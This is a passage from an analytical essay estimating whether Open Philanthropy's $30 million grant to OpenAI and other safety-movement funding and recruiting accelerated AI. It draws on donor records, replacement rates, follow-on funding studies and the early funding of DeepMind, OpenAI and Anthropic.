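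Few other donors were giving OpenAI much. According to Cause IQ, which compiles data on non-profits, OpenAI received $16.0 million in 2017 from YC Org, the charitable arm of Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. If Open Philanthropy's first $10 million also arrived that year, the two gave 78 percent of OpenAI's contributions for the year, which leaves about $7 million from everyone else. Some of YC Org's money came from Musk, who gave through it until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Listing Musk and YC Org as two separate replacements for the grant would therefore count some of the money twice.

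OpenAI, which Musk later sued, has published Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017 in which Musk complained about the other donors. Musk said he hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. The court's figures suggest his share was nearer 54 percent for 2016 and 2017 together, though they include the weeks after the conversation. He also said that he had tried hard to get Bill Gates to donate, but Gates didn't even visit the office, and that many of the people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He admitted that Moskovitz had donated, but said Moskovitz never came in person. Musk was also trying to persuade the founders to join Tesla, so he had a reason to make fundraising sound hopeless.

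A $10 million gap in 2017 would have been difficult for OpenAI. A widely repeated figure puts its cloud-computing bill that year at $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, which implies total spending of about $32 million. The tax filing gives $28.7 million, so the cloud bill was closer to 28 percent. On either total, $10 million was about a third of OpenAI's spending, and cancelling all its cloud computing would have saved less than one $10 million payment from Open Philanthropy.

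OpenAI did have insiders who could help at short notice. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that its assets in 2016 included a $10 million loan from Altman. By the end of that year its total liabilities were under $100,000, so the loan was no longer outstanding. Altman had once lent the lab as much as a year's grant payment, so he might have done so again.

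### What happened when Musk stopped

Musk's withdrawal as a donor to OpenAI is the closest thing to an experiment. He had been giving $20 million a year, twice Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. If OpenAI's donors were easy to replace, others should have made up the lost funding when he stopped.

To some extent, other donors did step in. Contributions to OpenAI rose by half in 2018, and its spending rose by 80 percent. The Verge's list of major donors includes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Gabe Newell of the games company Valve, Amazon's cloud business and Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. Even Musk paid just under $10 million more in rent after he left the board in February 2018. According to OpenAI, he had congratulated the founders on a successful round of fundraising that January.

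I still hesitate to conclude that these donors would have replaced Open Philanthropy too. The money that replaced Musk's was no longer available to replace anyone else's, and OpenAI had presumably already asked the obvious donors when it fell $50 million short of its goal.

Some of the new money may also have been Open Philanthropy's own. OpenAI disclosed in *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, that an unnamed donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 and that the money had arrived in 2018. The sum equals what Open Philanthropy still owed after its first payment, but the timing fits less well, because Open Philanthropy had planned to pay it over two years. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, everyone else gave about $30 million in 2018, well short of what OpenAI spent. OpenAI ended that year with little in reserve and liabilities of $23.8 million, up from $3.4 million a year before,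 so it would have struggled to cover another $20 million by taking on more liabilities.

However, Brockman wrote in November 2017 that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". If he meant it, OpenAI could have waited some months for replacement money without slowing down much. But he was working out what to tell Musk, and the line may be part of a draft statement. Just before that line, he estimated that OpenAI would need up to $150 million for 2018, three times what it later raised. The note is decent evidence that money was not holding the lab back that autumn, but poor evidence about the following year.

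The replacement rate therefore probably differed for each payment. The rates below are illustrative guesses, but their order is based on the record.

| Payment | Guessed replacement rate | Reason | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million in 2017 | 80% | Musk was still giving in the spring and had promised to cover gaps | $2 million |
| $10 million in 2018 | 30% | Musk had stopped and OpenAI missed its goal by half | $7 million |
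| $10 million in 2019 | 90% | Microsoft invested $1 billion in July | $1 million |

The total is $10 million, which implies an overall replacement rate of 67 percent. If the second and third payments both came in 2018, as the $20 million pledge might suggest, the total would be $16 million under the same guesses, so learning the name of one donor could raise the estimate by more than half.

### The argument over the board seat

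People close to the dispute have argued about replacement in an online discussion of what Open Philanthropy did with its seat on OpenAI's board. One commenter, who wrote of the funder as "we", had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about them. The commenter thought that people who weighed the benefits of the seat against the harms of the grant were wrongly assuming that the grant had helped create OpenAI, and put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". That is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was more than a year old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant.

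The commenter expected that, without the grant, OpenAI would have run low on money sooner, so it would have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, the other early funders might have committed more.

Another participant replied that most critics imagine a different baseline, in which OpenAI exists but moves more slowly because it has less money or has to accept a worse deal from investors. A board seat seemed like a lot for OpenAI to give up, and the participant wondered why it would do so if it could raise the money elsewhere on better terms.

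The commenter answered that young companies routinely give major investors board seats and don't see this as giving up much. Altman's attitude had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, but that it was fine if it didn't. The commenter thought OpenAI would have found a roughly equal investment elsewhere, and hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

Another critic asked whether OpenAI, without the grant, would have achieved enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its money ran out. The commenter saw no reason to think OpenAI's survival depended on such a large investment. It would only have needed to raise another $30 million when its money ran low, at whatever valuation it could get, and it could have done that with a much less impressive model. In theory it could also have called on the original $1 billion pledge.

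The critic then offered a model. Research at the frontier is like drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a winning ball, meaning a spectacular AI model. The chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With no other money, a $30 million grant pays for 30 draws and gives a 26 percent chance of success. The critic conceded that the grant matters less if the lab has plenty of other money. OpenAI received about $103 million from other donors between 2016 and 2020. If, for illustration, other money pays for 100 draws, the chance of success is 63 percent without the grant and 73 percent with its 30 additional draws. If other donors would have replaced 80 percent of the grant, it adds only six draws and raises the chance by about two percentage points.

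The commenter thought the analogy was bad, and cited experience on the board of Vicarious, an AI company that did nothing but research for most of its life. Vicarious had raised money in many rounds. Each time, it needed some smaller achievements along the way and an investor who was excited by its story. When it later earned a little revenue from robotics, investors valued it less.

The commenter was arguing, in terms of the urn, that it also holds many small prizes, each enough to pay for more draws. If each draw had a 10 percent chance of yielding a small prize, a lab with 100 draws would be almost certain to find one, and 30 more draws would make no noticeable difference to its survival. The extra draws could still help the lab find the big prize sooner, which is what the critics care about. The urn also leaves out that researchers learn from failed experiments, so the odds should improve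 with each draw.

The commenter's case is strongest for early 2017, because OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy only for safety money, which suggests it wasn't desperate for funding. The $1 billion pledge is much weaker evidence, because the donors paid little of it. Vicarious is only one example, and it kept finding investors. A director of a lab that had run out of money might have drawn a different lesson.

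### Which records could settle it

If the grant only postponed OpenAI's next fundraising, the delay was at most about seven months, which is how long $30 million would have lasted at OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019. The plan was far enough along to be announced seven months earlier, in August 2018, since Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet on 31 August.

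Investors may not have been ready to replace the grant. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who testified that most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims before Microsoft invested. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about a planned commercial venture, and Scott wondered whether the big donors knew. Microsoft's internal discussions from that year could show whether it would have invested earlier, and how much. If it would have paid the full $1 billion by the end of 2018, the commenter's hope that the grant slowed OpenAI down becomes quite plausible. If it would have refused, OpenAI would have had to find a smaller investor or cut its spending, as the critics suppose.

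The most useful record for judging whether other money would have fully replaced the grant would be a list of everyone OpenAI asked for money in 2016 and 2017, with their answers. Offers that OpenAI turned down or left unused after March 2017 would support the commenter, while repeated refusals from donors would support the critics. The pledge documents would show whether donors had bound themselves to pay, and the bank records would show who sent the $20 million.

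## Setting early grants beside later billions

Even a good estimate of what the grant added between 2017 and 2019 doesn't cover its later effects. AI companies have since raised and spent thousands of times as much as the grant provided. Some people conclude that the grant was too small to matter, while others argue that early money is worth far more per dollar than late money because everything later depends on it.

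### The grant's share of later sums

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and, by most reports, another $10 billion in January 2023. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion funding round. According to press reports that Deutscher (2026) covered in November, it has since raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic listed on the stock market the same month. Anthropic (2026) reported receiving about $91.6 billion from the public sale. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately, for a total of $117.6 billion before fees.

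The largest technology companies spend even more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put five companies' planned capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) for 2026 at up to $828 billion in total. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion.

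| Date | Later sum | Amount | The $30 million grant as a share | Later dollars per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion | 3% | 33 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft's later investment in OpenAI | $10 billion | 0.3% | 333 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's funding round | $122 billion | 0.025% | 4,067 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's public and private share sales | $117.6 billion | 0.026% | 3,920 |
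| 2026 | Capital spending by five technology companies | up to $828 billion | 0.0036% | 27,600 |

At their 2026 rate, the five companies spend $30 million, the size of the grant, about every 19 minutes. Yet one yearly payment from the grant was more than a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. How large the grant looks depends at least as much on the sum it is compared with as on the grant itself.

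### Comparing like with like

Totals for a single event can differ a good deal. When Anthropic's shares began trading, The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the amount raised at $81 billion. That matches 980 million shares at $83 each, before the banks used their option to buy 147 million more. Those extra shares brought the public sale to $93.5 billion, and the private sale brought the total to $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold some of the shares, so Anthropic received $117.6 billion.

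Those $2 billion illustrate a danger of mixing grants with equity. All of a grant reaches the lab, while money that buys shares may go to earlier shareholders. A valuation isn't money raised. In March, OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion, but the round gave it at most $122 billion to spend. Dividing the grant by the valuation instead of the round makes the grant look about seven times smaller.

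Even the $122 billion includes promises, since OpenAI called it "committed capital". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round comes to $87 billion and the grant's share rises from 0.025 to 0.034 percent. OpenAI's first donors also paid far less than they had announced.

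Adding commitments to payments can distort the technology companies' figures even more. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Google spent $51.4 billion on capital assets in the third quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with $924 billion in future purchase commitments. Adding those commitments would more than double the five companies' $828 billion total, although Google will pay them over several years.

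The periods must match too. Open Philanthropy spread its $30 million over three years, so a fair comparison with one year of capital spending uses $10 million, or one dollar in 82,800. Fitzgerald puts the spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $515 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and at over $2 trillion for the companies' whole history. A writer can make the grant look almost four times smaller by using the second figure instead of the first. The choice of period also affects comparisons with funding rounds. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) lists two earlier rounds, of $6.6 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion in March 2025. The three rounds total about $169 billion in 18 months.

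Adding the labs' funding to the technology companies' spending would count some money twice. OpenAI rents computers from Amazon, so a dollar that Amazon invests in OpenAI may come back as rent for a data centre that Amazon has already counted as capital spending. Also, not all capital spending is for AI. Amazon's was $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business.

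### Was the grant too small to matter?

Concluding from such figures that the grant didn't matter assumes that the later money would have come regardless. This is fairly believable for the $828 billion. Most of the companies spending it were already rich in 2017, and none of them needed a donation to OpenAI to become so. Microsoft's operations alone brought in almost $183 billion in cash in its latest financial year. But although these companies could pay without the grant, ChatGPT helped persuade them to spend so much on AI. If the grant brought ChatGPT forward, it may have brought some of their spending forward too.

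The assumption is weaker for Microsoft's first billion. Microsoft had doubts about OpenAI, and OpenAI was short of donations, so a slightly less impressive lab might have had to wait longer or accept less money.

The grant could still have mattered even if all the later money would have come on the same day without it. The petrol for Ana's lift cost very little compared with the shop's yearly turnover, but we can't tell from that when the shop opened. OpenAI spent only $80 million in 2017 and 2018 together. If the grant let its researchers learn something sooner, Microsoft's billion went to a lab that was further along than it would otherwise have been. To show that the grant was too small to matter, a sceptic would also have to argue that this head start was trivial or soon disappeared, perhaps because OpenAI later had to wait for chips, or because another lab would have published the same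 idea.

### Did everything later rest on it?

Inverting the same ratio can lead to the opposite inference. OpenAI's 2026 round raised $4,067 for every dollar of the grant, so critics may blame Open Philanthropy for bringing in that money, and admirers may praise it for doing so. Both assume that the later money depended on results that the grant paid for.

Before Microsoft invested, OpenAI was best known for software that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2 and for GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. The grant was for general support, so financial records are unlikely to link it to either project. An evaluator should ask what OpenAI would have cut if it had had less money. If its managers would have protected both projects and shrunk the robotics group, the grant made a difference only to robotics, regardless of which bills it paid. In that case, it probably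 had little effect on Microsoft's decision to invest.

*Follow-on funding* is later money that a grantee raises partly because earlier money let it show results or gain credibility. Its expected size is:

expected follow-on funding = later sum × change in the probability of raising it

The next table applies this formula to Microsoft's $1 billion, with invented probabilities.

| Chance of the investment without the grant | Chance with the grant | Expected follow-on funding | Per grant dollar |
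|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | $0 | $0 |
| 59% | 60% | $10 million | $0.33 |
| 57% | 60% | $30 million | $1 |
| 50% | 60% | $100 million | $3.33 |
| 0% | 100% | $1 billion | $33 |

The top row applies if the later money would have come regardless, and the bottom row applies if all of it came because of the grant. Under the illustrative replacement rates in the previous section, the net addition in 2017 and 2018 was $9 million, about a ninth of what OpenAI spent in those years. A lab with a ninth less money could plausibly have been three percentage points less likely to win Microsoft over, which would be enough for the grant to have brought in as much as it cost. It is much less plausible that the chance would have fallen to zero, as the bottom row requires.

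The grant equals 3% of Microsoft's first investment, so if it made that investment 3 percentage points more likely, it would have brought in, in expectation, as much money as the grant itself. For OpenAI's 2026 round, the same threshold is only 0.025 points, an effect too small to measure. Because the threshold falls as the later sum grows, a tiny share doesn't show that the grant brought in little money, nor does it show that the grant had any influence.

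Crediting an early funder with all later money also produces impossible totals. Musk, YC Org and Open Philanthropy all gave to OpenAI before 2019, and Microsoft sold it cheap computing. If each gets credit for the whole $122 billion round, the total is $488 billion, four times what was raised. If OpenAI needed all four to survive, each figure could be a correct estimate of the money that would not have been raised without that contributor, but it makes no sense to add the figures together.

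Follow-on funding for OpenAI may also include money that would have gone to other AI companies. Nvidia and Microsoft both took part in OpenAI's March round and bought Anthropic shares in November. If OpenAI had been a weaker company, they might have put more into its rivals. Only money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI counts in full toward a claim about the pace of the whole field.

### Studies of follow-on funding

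Economists have measured follow-on funding among small firms that applied for research grants. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme requires federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the firms that applied to the Department of Energy for these grants.

Firms apply to a competition on a narrow topic, such as solar-powered desalination, and officials rank them. The average competition has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. A separate office decides how many firms will get an award, and the officials don't know that number when they rank the firms. A firm that just wins should therefore be much like one that just loses, apart from the money, so comparing the two comes close to a randomized experiment. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

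Sabrina Howell had data on 7,436 firms, but the rankings went back only to 1995. More than 4,500 firms applied from 1995 to 2013, according to her later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019). The best-known result is in the early version of her study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). A first-stage award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and more than two-thirds of the effect came within two years. About 11 awards, costing $1.7 million in total, therefore led to one more firm with venture capital.

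Howell concluded that the awards helped because firms used the money to show that their technology worked. For example, Oscilla Power, a Seattle firm that wanted to generate electricity from ocean waves, won an award in May 2011 for engineering and prototype tests. In November it raised $1.6 million from investors, and its chief executive said that the tests had helped. Howell found little support for another explanation, that investors treated the award as a sign of quality. The officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would do well, so investors had no good reason to rely on them, and nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed thought the awards had no value as a sign of quality.

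The programme's second-stage grants, of up to $1 million, were much less successful. Howell estimated that their effect on venture capital was tiny or even negative, though the estimates were imprecise. Many of the best firms had already found investors by then, and just over half of those didn't apply for a second grant. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, she adds that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. In 2000, Scott Wallsten had also found that the programme crowded out private funding.

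*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used the same design to study US Air Force awards from 2017 to 2019. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that had never won an award under the programme. The Air Force specified what it wanted in "Conventional" competitions, such as a substitute for silver paint on aircraft, and let firms propose their own ideas in "Open" ones. Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by 12 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 7 percent. Conventional awards had no positive effect, either in those years or earlier.

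European results are closer to Howell's first study. In *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, Santoleri, Mina and colleagues examined a European Union programme that awarded €50,000 for feasibility studies and between €0.5 million and €2.5 million for research, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. The grants made firms more likely to attract private equity investors. Some applicants received a "quality stamp" but no money, and their performance didn't improve. However, research on Chinese subsidies suggests that official approval also helped firms raise money.

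### From small energy firms to OpenAI

Howell's result can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of the $30 million grant to OpenAI. The same money would have paid for 200 awards of $150,000, which by her result would have helped 18 more firms get venture capital. But OpenAI was a single lab, and its grant was 200 times as large as one of those awards.

Her comparison applies to firms near the cut-off, which had about a 10 percent chance of finding venture capital without an award. OpenAI had famous founders and rich backers. If a lab already has a 95 percent chance of finding money, a grant can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. OpenAI also had no shares to sell until it set up its for-profit arm, so for most of the grant period it could not have taken venture capital in the ordinary way.

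Energy start-ups need more capital and more time than the software and biotechnology companies that venture capitalists usually back, and outsiders find it hard to judge whether their technology works. Howell found the largest effects among the youngest firms, in new industries such as solar and wind, and when venture capital was scarce.

OpenAI resembled the firms Howell studied in some respects. It needed a great deal of capital, had no product, and still had to convince Microsoft. It was also in San Francisco, and Howell found that awards did more to attract investors in cities with plenty of venture capital. Grants could well have helped OpenAI in the way she describes, by paying for a demonstration that then convinced an investor, even though her estimate of nine percentage points doesn't apply to it.

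But if the mechanism did operate, Musk and the other first donors probably deserve more of the credit than Open Philanthropy, because they had already paid for more than a year of research when it announced its grant. In this respect the grant is less like the first-stage awards than the second-stage ones, which had little or no effect on venture capital.

The Air Force study seems to support more strongly the idea that the grant attracted investors, because OpenAI, like the winners of Open awards, could choose its own projects. But Howell and colleagues think those awards worked partly because a start-up could show investors that the military might become a large customer, and Open Philanthropy wasn't going to buy anything from OpenAI.

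The American and European findings also make it less likely that Open Philanthropy's endorsement, rather than its money, brought in investors. Microsoft could send its own engineers to look at OpenAI's work, so it had little need for a charitable funder's opinion. None of these studies tested whether an endorsement attracts researchers.

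## Would the labs, people and methods have appeared anyway?

The studies of follow-on funding start with an organisation that already exists, but critics of the safety funders often claim that people worried about AI helped create the leading labs, along with some of the researchers and methods that made them successful. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that his community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The blog Marginal Revolution reproduced his comment in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), and its co-writer, the economist Tyler Cowen, agreed about the influence and congratulated the community on it.

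The usual argument against crediting a grant with accelerating AI is that somebody else would have done the work it funded. This is nearly always true over a long enough period, so an evaluator has to work out who else could have done the work, whether they wanted to, and how much later they would have done it.

### Who else would have paid for DeepMind

In 2010 DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had no product, no revenue and no obvious way to earn any. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026) quotes Hassabis recalling that "finding initial funding for this was very hard". The angel investor who wrote the post admits that he would have turned DeepMind down too.

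DeepMind's founders found an investor through a personal contact. millicosm's *Book Review* recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected AI to transform the world. There they met Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could destroy humanity, and he introduced them to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. According to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, Thiel had never invested outside the United States before. His fund held about 27 percent of DeepMind when Google bought it, more than any one of the founders. This introduction was therefore probably the safety movement's most valuable contribution to DeepMind, but it cost nothing and won't appear in any list of grants.

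Tallinn's money was much easier to replace. Remmelt's list calls it a seed investment, but Tallinn says he missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) puts the rounds at £2 million in February 2011, £15 million the following winter and £25 million in 2013.

DeepMind became much more attractive to investors between 2010 and 2013. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab, Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Soon Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy it, and Facebook offered more than Google. In 2013 DeepMind could probably have replaced a small investor within weeks. Without Thiel in 2010, it might have had to wait until the big companies took an interest, about three years after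 its first round, though Hassabis would presumably have kept asking other people for money.

### Who else would have built OpenAI

Safety donors didn't pay for OpenAI's founding. Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year later. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Tallinn offered to support the lab's safety research but never put money in.

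Their ideas are harder to rule out as an influence. Musk attended a conference on AI risk in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and he and Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had used what they heard there to double-cross him. But Musk was also bitter that DeepMind had rejected his bid, so he might have started a rival even if he had never worried about extinction. In one online exchange, a participant guessed that effective altruism had made OpenAI's founding perhaps 5 percent more likely, and another guessed over 50 percent. The guesses differed partly over whether older writers on AI risk, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counted as part of the movement.

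Several companies could easily have afforded to do what OpenAI did. Gwern, in *OpenAI mojo*, points out that DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab all had far more resources. He attributes OpenAI's lead to a handful of people, including Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who bet, just as scaling began to work, that language models would keep improving as they grew.

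Other companies were slow to follow OpenAI in betting on giant models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that after the lab released GPT-3 in 2020, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computers and train one giant model. Google had the money and expertise to do this, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them at the end of 2022, more than two years after OpenAI had shown that the bet was paying off. Without OpenAI, Google would have had no GPT-3 to copy and might have waited even longer. But computing was getting cheaper, so the bet became less risky each year.

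*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world where nobody worried about AI and none of the three labs existed. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese firms build large language models years later than in reality. By then chips are so much better that a model the size of GPT-4 costs millions of dollars rather than a hundred million, and by 2027 these firms have mostly caught up, having done very little safety work. The essay says its story isn't evidence, but it does show how a long initial delay could shrink if chips kept improving without AI labs to buy them. In the story, chips keep improving because a deal spreads the most advanced chipmaking technology to many firms. If in reality the labs' orders paid for much of the progress in chips, more of the delay would have lasted.

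### Who else would have paid for Anthropic

Safety investors were most important at Anthropic, where Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in the first round. Anthropic announced that it would use the money for research towards "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so the money was not only for safety.

Tallinn thinks this money was replaceable and says venture capitalists might even have offered the founders a better price. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy, and he allows that "aligned" investors may have helped them recruit. He points to other companies started by people who left OpenAI. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised more than $1 billion.

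That example comes from after ChatGPT, when investors were desperate to own part of an AI lab. In 2021 they were less sure. Matthew Clifford, a British technology investor, wrote when Anthropic launched that it had "almost become conventional wisdom" that start-ups couldn't compete with DeepMind and OpenAI. Still, Anthropic's founders had just built GPT-3, and a critic of Tallinn's investment conceded to him that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists that year.

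Semafor quotes Tallinn as saying that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", but also as worrying that backing Anthropic was "proliferation", since another lab would add to the competition. If his money only displaced other investors' money, Anthropic would have existed anyway and he didn't cause the proliferation. If Anthropic couldn't have started without him, his money didn't displace anything. The truth could be in between, but the more an investor's money displaces other funding, the less it adds to proliferation.

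The delays in this table are illustrative guesses, and they cover only the money, not introductions or ideas.

| Lab | Early money from safety donors and investors | Others able and willing to pay | Guessed delay to the lab without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Tallinn's stake of about 1 percent | Thiel from the start, later Musk, Google and Facebook | Under a month |
| OpenAI | None at its founding | Musk and other wealthy backers | None |
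| Anthropic | Tallinn's and Moskovitz's shares of the 2021 round | Venture capitalists, probably on harder terms | Up to six months |

### A world without Anthropic

People who defend or attack Anthropic usually compare the real world with one in which the company never existed. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*, one commenter thought that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put the money into a company that didn't care about alignment. On this view, Anthropic in effect taxes commercial interest in AI, at a rate the commenter put very roughly at 50 percent, and spends the proceeds on alignment.

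Another commenter replied that Amazon would have had nothing comparable to invest in. This commenter argued that Anthropic's founders had been largely responsible for OpenAI's success in scaling up its GPT models, so without them no other start-up would have come close to rivalling OpenAI. Someone then asked why a new company couldn't simply have hired people away from the top labs.

One side of the discussion argued that Inflection, a start-up co-founded by Suleyman, and Musk's xAI started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. The other side thought both companies would have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. A participant on this side then explained that they had been imagining Anthropic turning down Amazon's money, not a world without Anthropic, so the two sides had been using different baselines.

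Without Anthropic, Google might still have rivalled OpenAI. It had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared. The claim that no other start-up would have come close for a year or two is more plausible than the claim that no other company could have. Anthropic's founders might also have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have had a weaker rival and a stronger research team. It isn't clear whether the field as a whole would have moved faster or slower in that case.

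The argument that ChatGPT would have drawn in rivals anyway assumes that OpenAI would have released it on the same day even without Anthropic. But according to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, OpenAI rushed it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Christiano, who led some of OpenAI's early alignment work, thinks the public would have discovered how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so if he and Mallaby are both right, the rumour brought the boom forward by a few months at most.

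In 2026 an AI safety researcher made the broader argument that critics of Anthropic fail to compare it with a world in which OpenAI and Google lead the field by themselves. The researcher doubted that such a world would have as much testing of models for dangerous behaviour, or as much cooperation between labs and the British government's AI Security Institute. It would also lack the money that Anthropic's shareholders may give to AI safety, which the researcher expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The researcher was still unsure whether Anthropic had been good for the world overall.

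Some of this safety work might also have appeared anyway. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach notes that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that large labs under similar pressure from regulators may have developed them in parallel. In a discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might also have developed anyway because companies have commercial reasons to understand their own products. Anyone who says that rivals would soon have matched Anthropic's models should be equally ready to say that they would have matched its safety research, and vice versa.

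The donations depend on who owns the shares. If venture capitalists had bought Tallinn's shares in 2021, Anthropic's models and research would be much the same, but the profits on that stake would have gone to people less likely to spend them on AI safety. This is a good defence for an investor whose money was easy to replace, because the investment would have changed the pace of AI very little and future donations a lot. The founders' and employees' donations don't support this defence, because founders and employees would have owned shares whoever invested. Tallinn has admitted that he gave less than he wanted to because such stakes were hard to sell. The November share sales described earlier made Anthropic a listed company, which should ease that problem, but they came more than five years after he invested.

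### How replaceable are people?

If OpenAI hires Clara, who does 100 units of useful work a year, and the next-best candidate, Dev, would have done 90, hiring Clara adds 10 units a year. The smaller this gap between the person hired and the person who would otherwise have got the job, the higher the hired person's *replaceability*.

The field's gain depends on where Clara and Dev would otherwise have worked. If Clara had a job offer from DeepMind, her choice mostly moves work from one lab to another. If she would have become a doctor instead, and Dev finds a job at another AI lab, the field gains roughly one researcher. The gap between a hire and the next-best candidate is also much larger when a lab has more vacancies than good candidates. Sutskever complained in 2017 that OpenAI didn't have enough smart people, and a job that one person turns down at a lab like that may stay unfilled.

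Greenblatt estimated that staff with effective altruist motives brought AI forward by six months to three years, which is the best-known claim of this kind. In the discussion under Remmelt's post, he said that most people he talked to thought the effect was smaller. Laing was surprised that hiring effective altruists instead of other people could have made so much difference. The estimate can be right only if these recruits were far better than the people who would otherwise have been hired, or if they made an important decision that others would have got wrong.

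The second possibility is more plausible, and the obvious candidate is the decision to build GPT-3. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj draws on Hao's book to describe how Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in Microsoft's new supercomputer for one language model, when many of his colleagues doubted it would work and some wanted to go more gradually. henryaj also credits a small group of effective altruists with discovering early that models improve predictably with size, which made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training them much less risky. He admits that all this might have happened without them. Amodei had the support of OpenAI's other leaders, and Sutskever and Radford, who did as much as anyone to develop the GPT models, didn't come from the safety movement.

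Greenblatt says the grant wasn't responsible for most of these people working at OpenAI, and the most important cases support this. Amodei and Christiano were already at the lab when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it can't be why they joined, though it may have helped to keep them there.

Even so, a small share of a large effect can be important. For example, if Greenblatt's range is right and the grant accounts for 5 percent of the effect, through people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, the grant would have brought AI forward by 9 to 55 days. At 1 percent, the range is 2 to 11 days. The grant's effect on recruitment was negligible only if Greenblatt's estimate is wrong or almost nobody joined or stayed because of the grant.

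### Evidence on recruits and stars

One way to find that share is to ask people what drew them in. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed a little over 200 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work that it valued for the long-term future. Respondents could name books, friends, organisations and events, which helps to show whether grants or ideas drew in more people. But people are poor judges of what they would have done without a particular influence, and several organisations may each have been enough to draw in the same person. Open Philanthropy also chose respondents whose work it hoped to encourage, so the survey provides little evidence about people who took jobs speeding up AI. An evaluator of the OpenAI grant would need to ask similar questions of everyone who joined the lab between 2017 and 2020 and those who turned it down.

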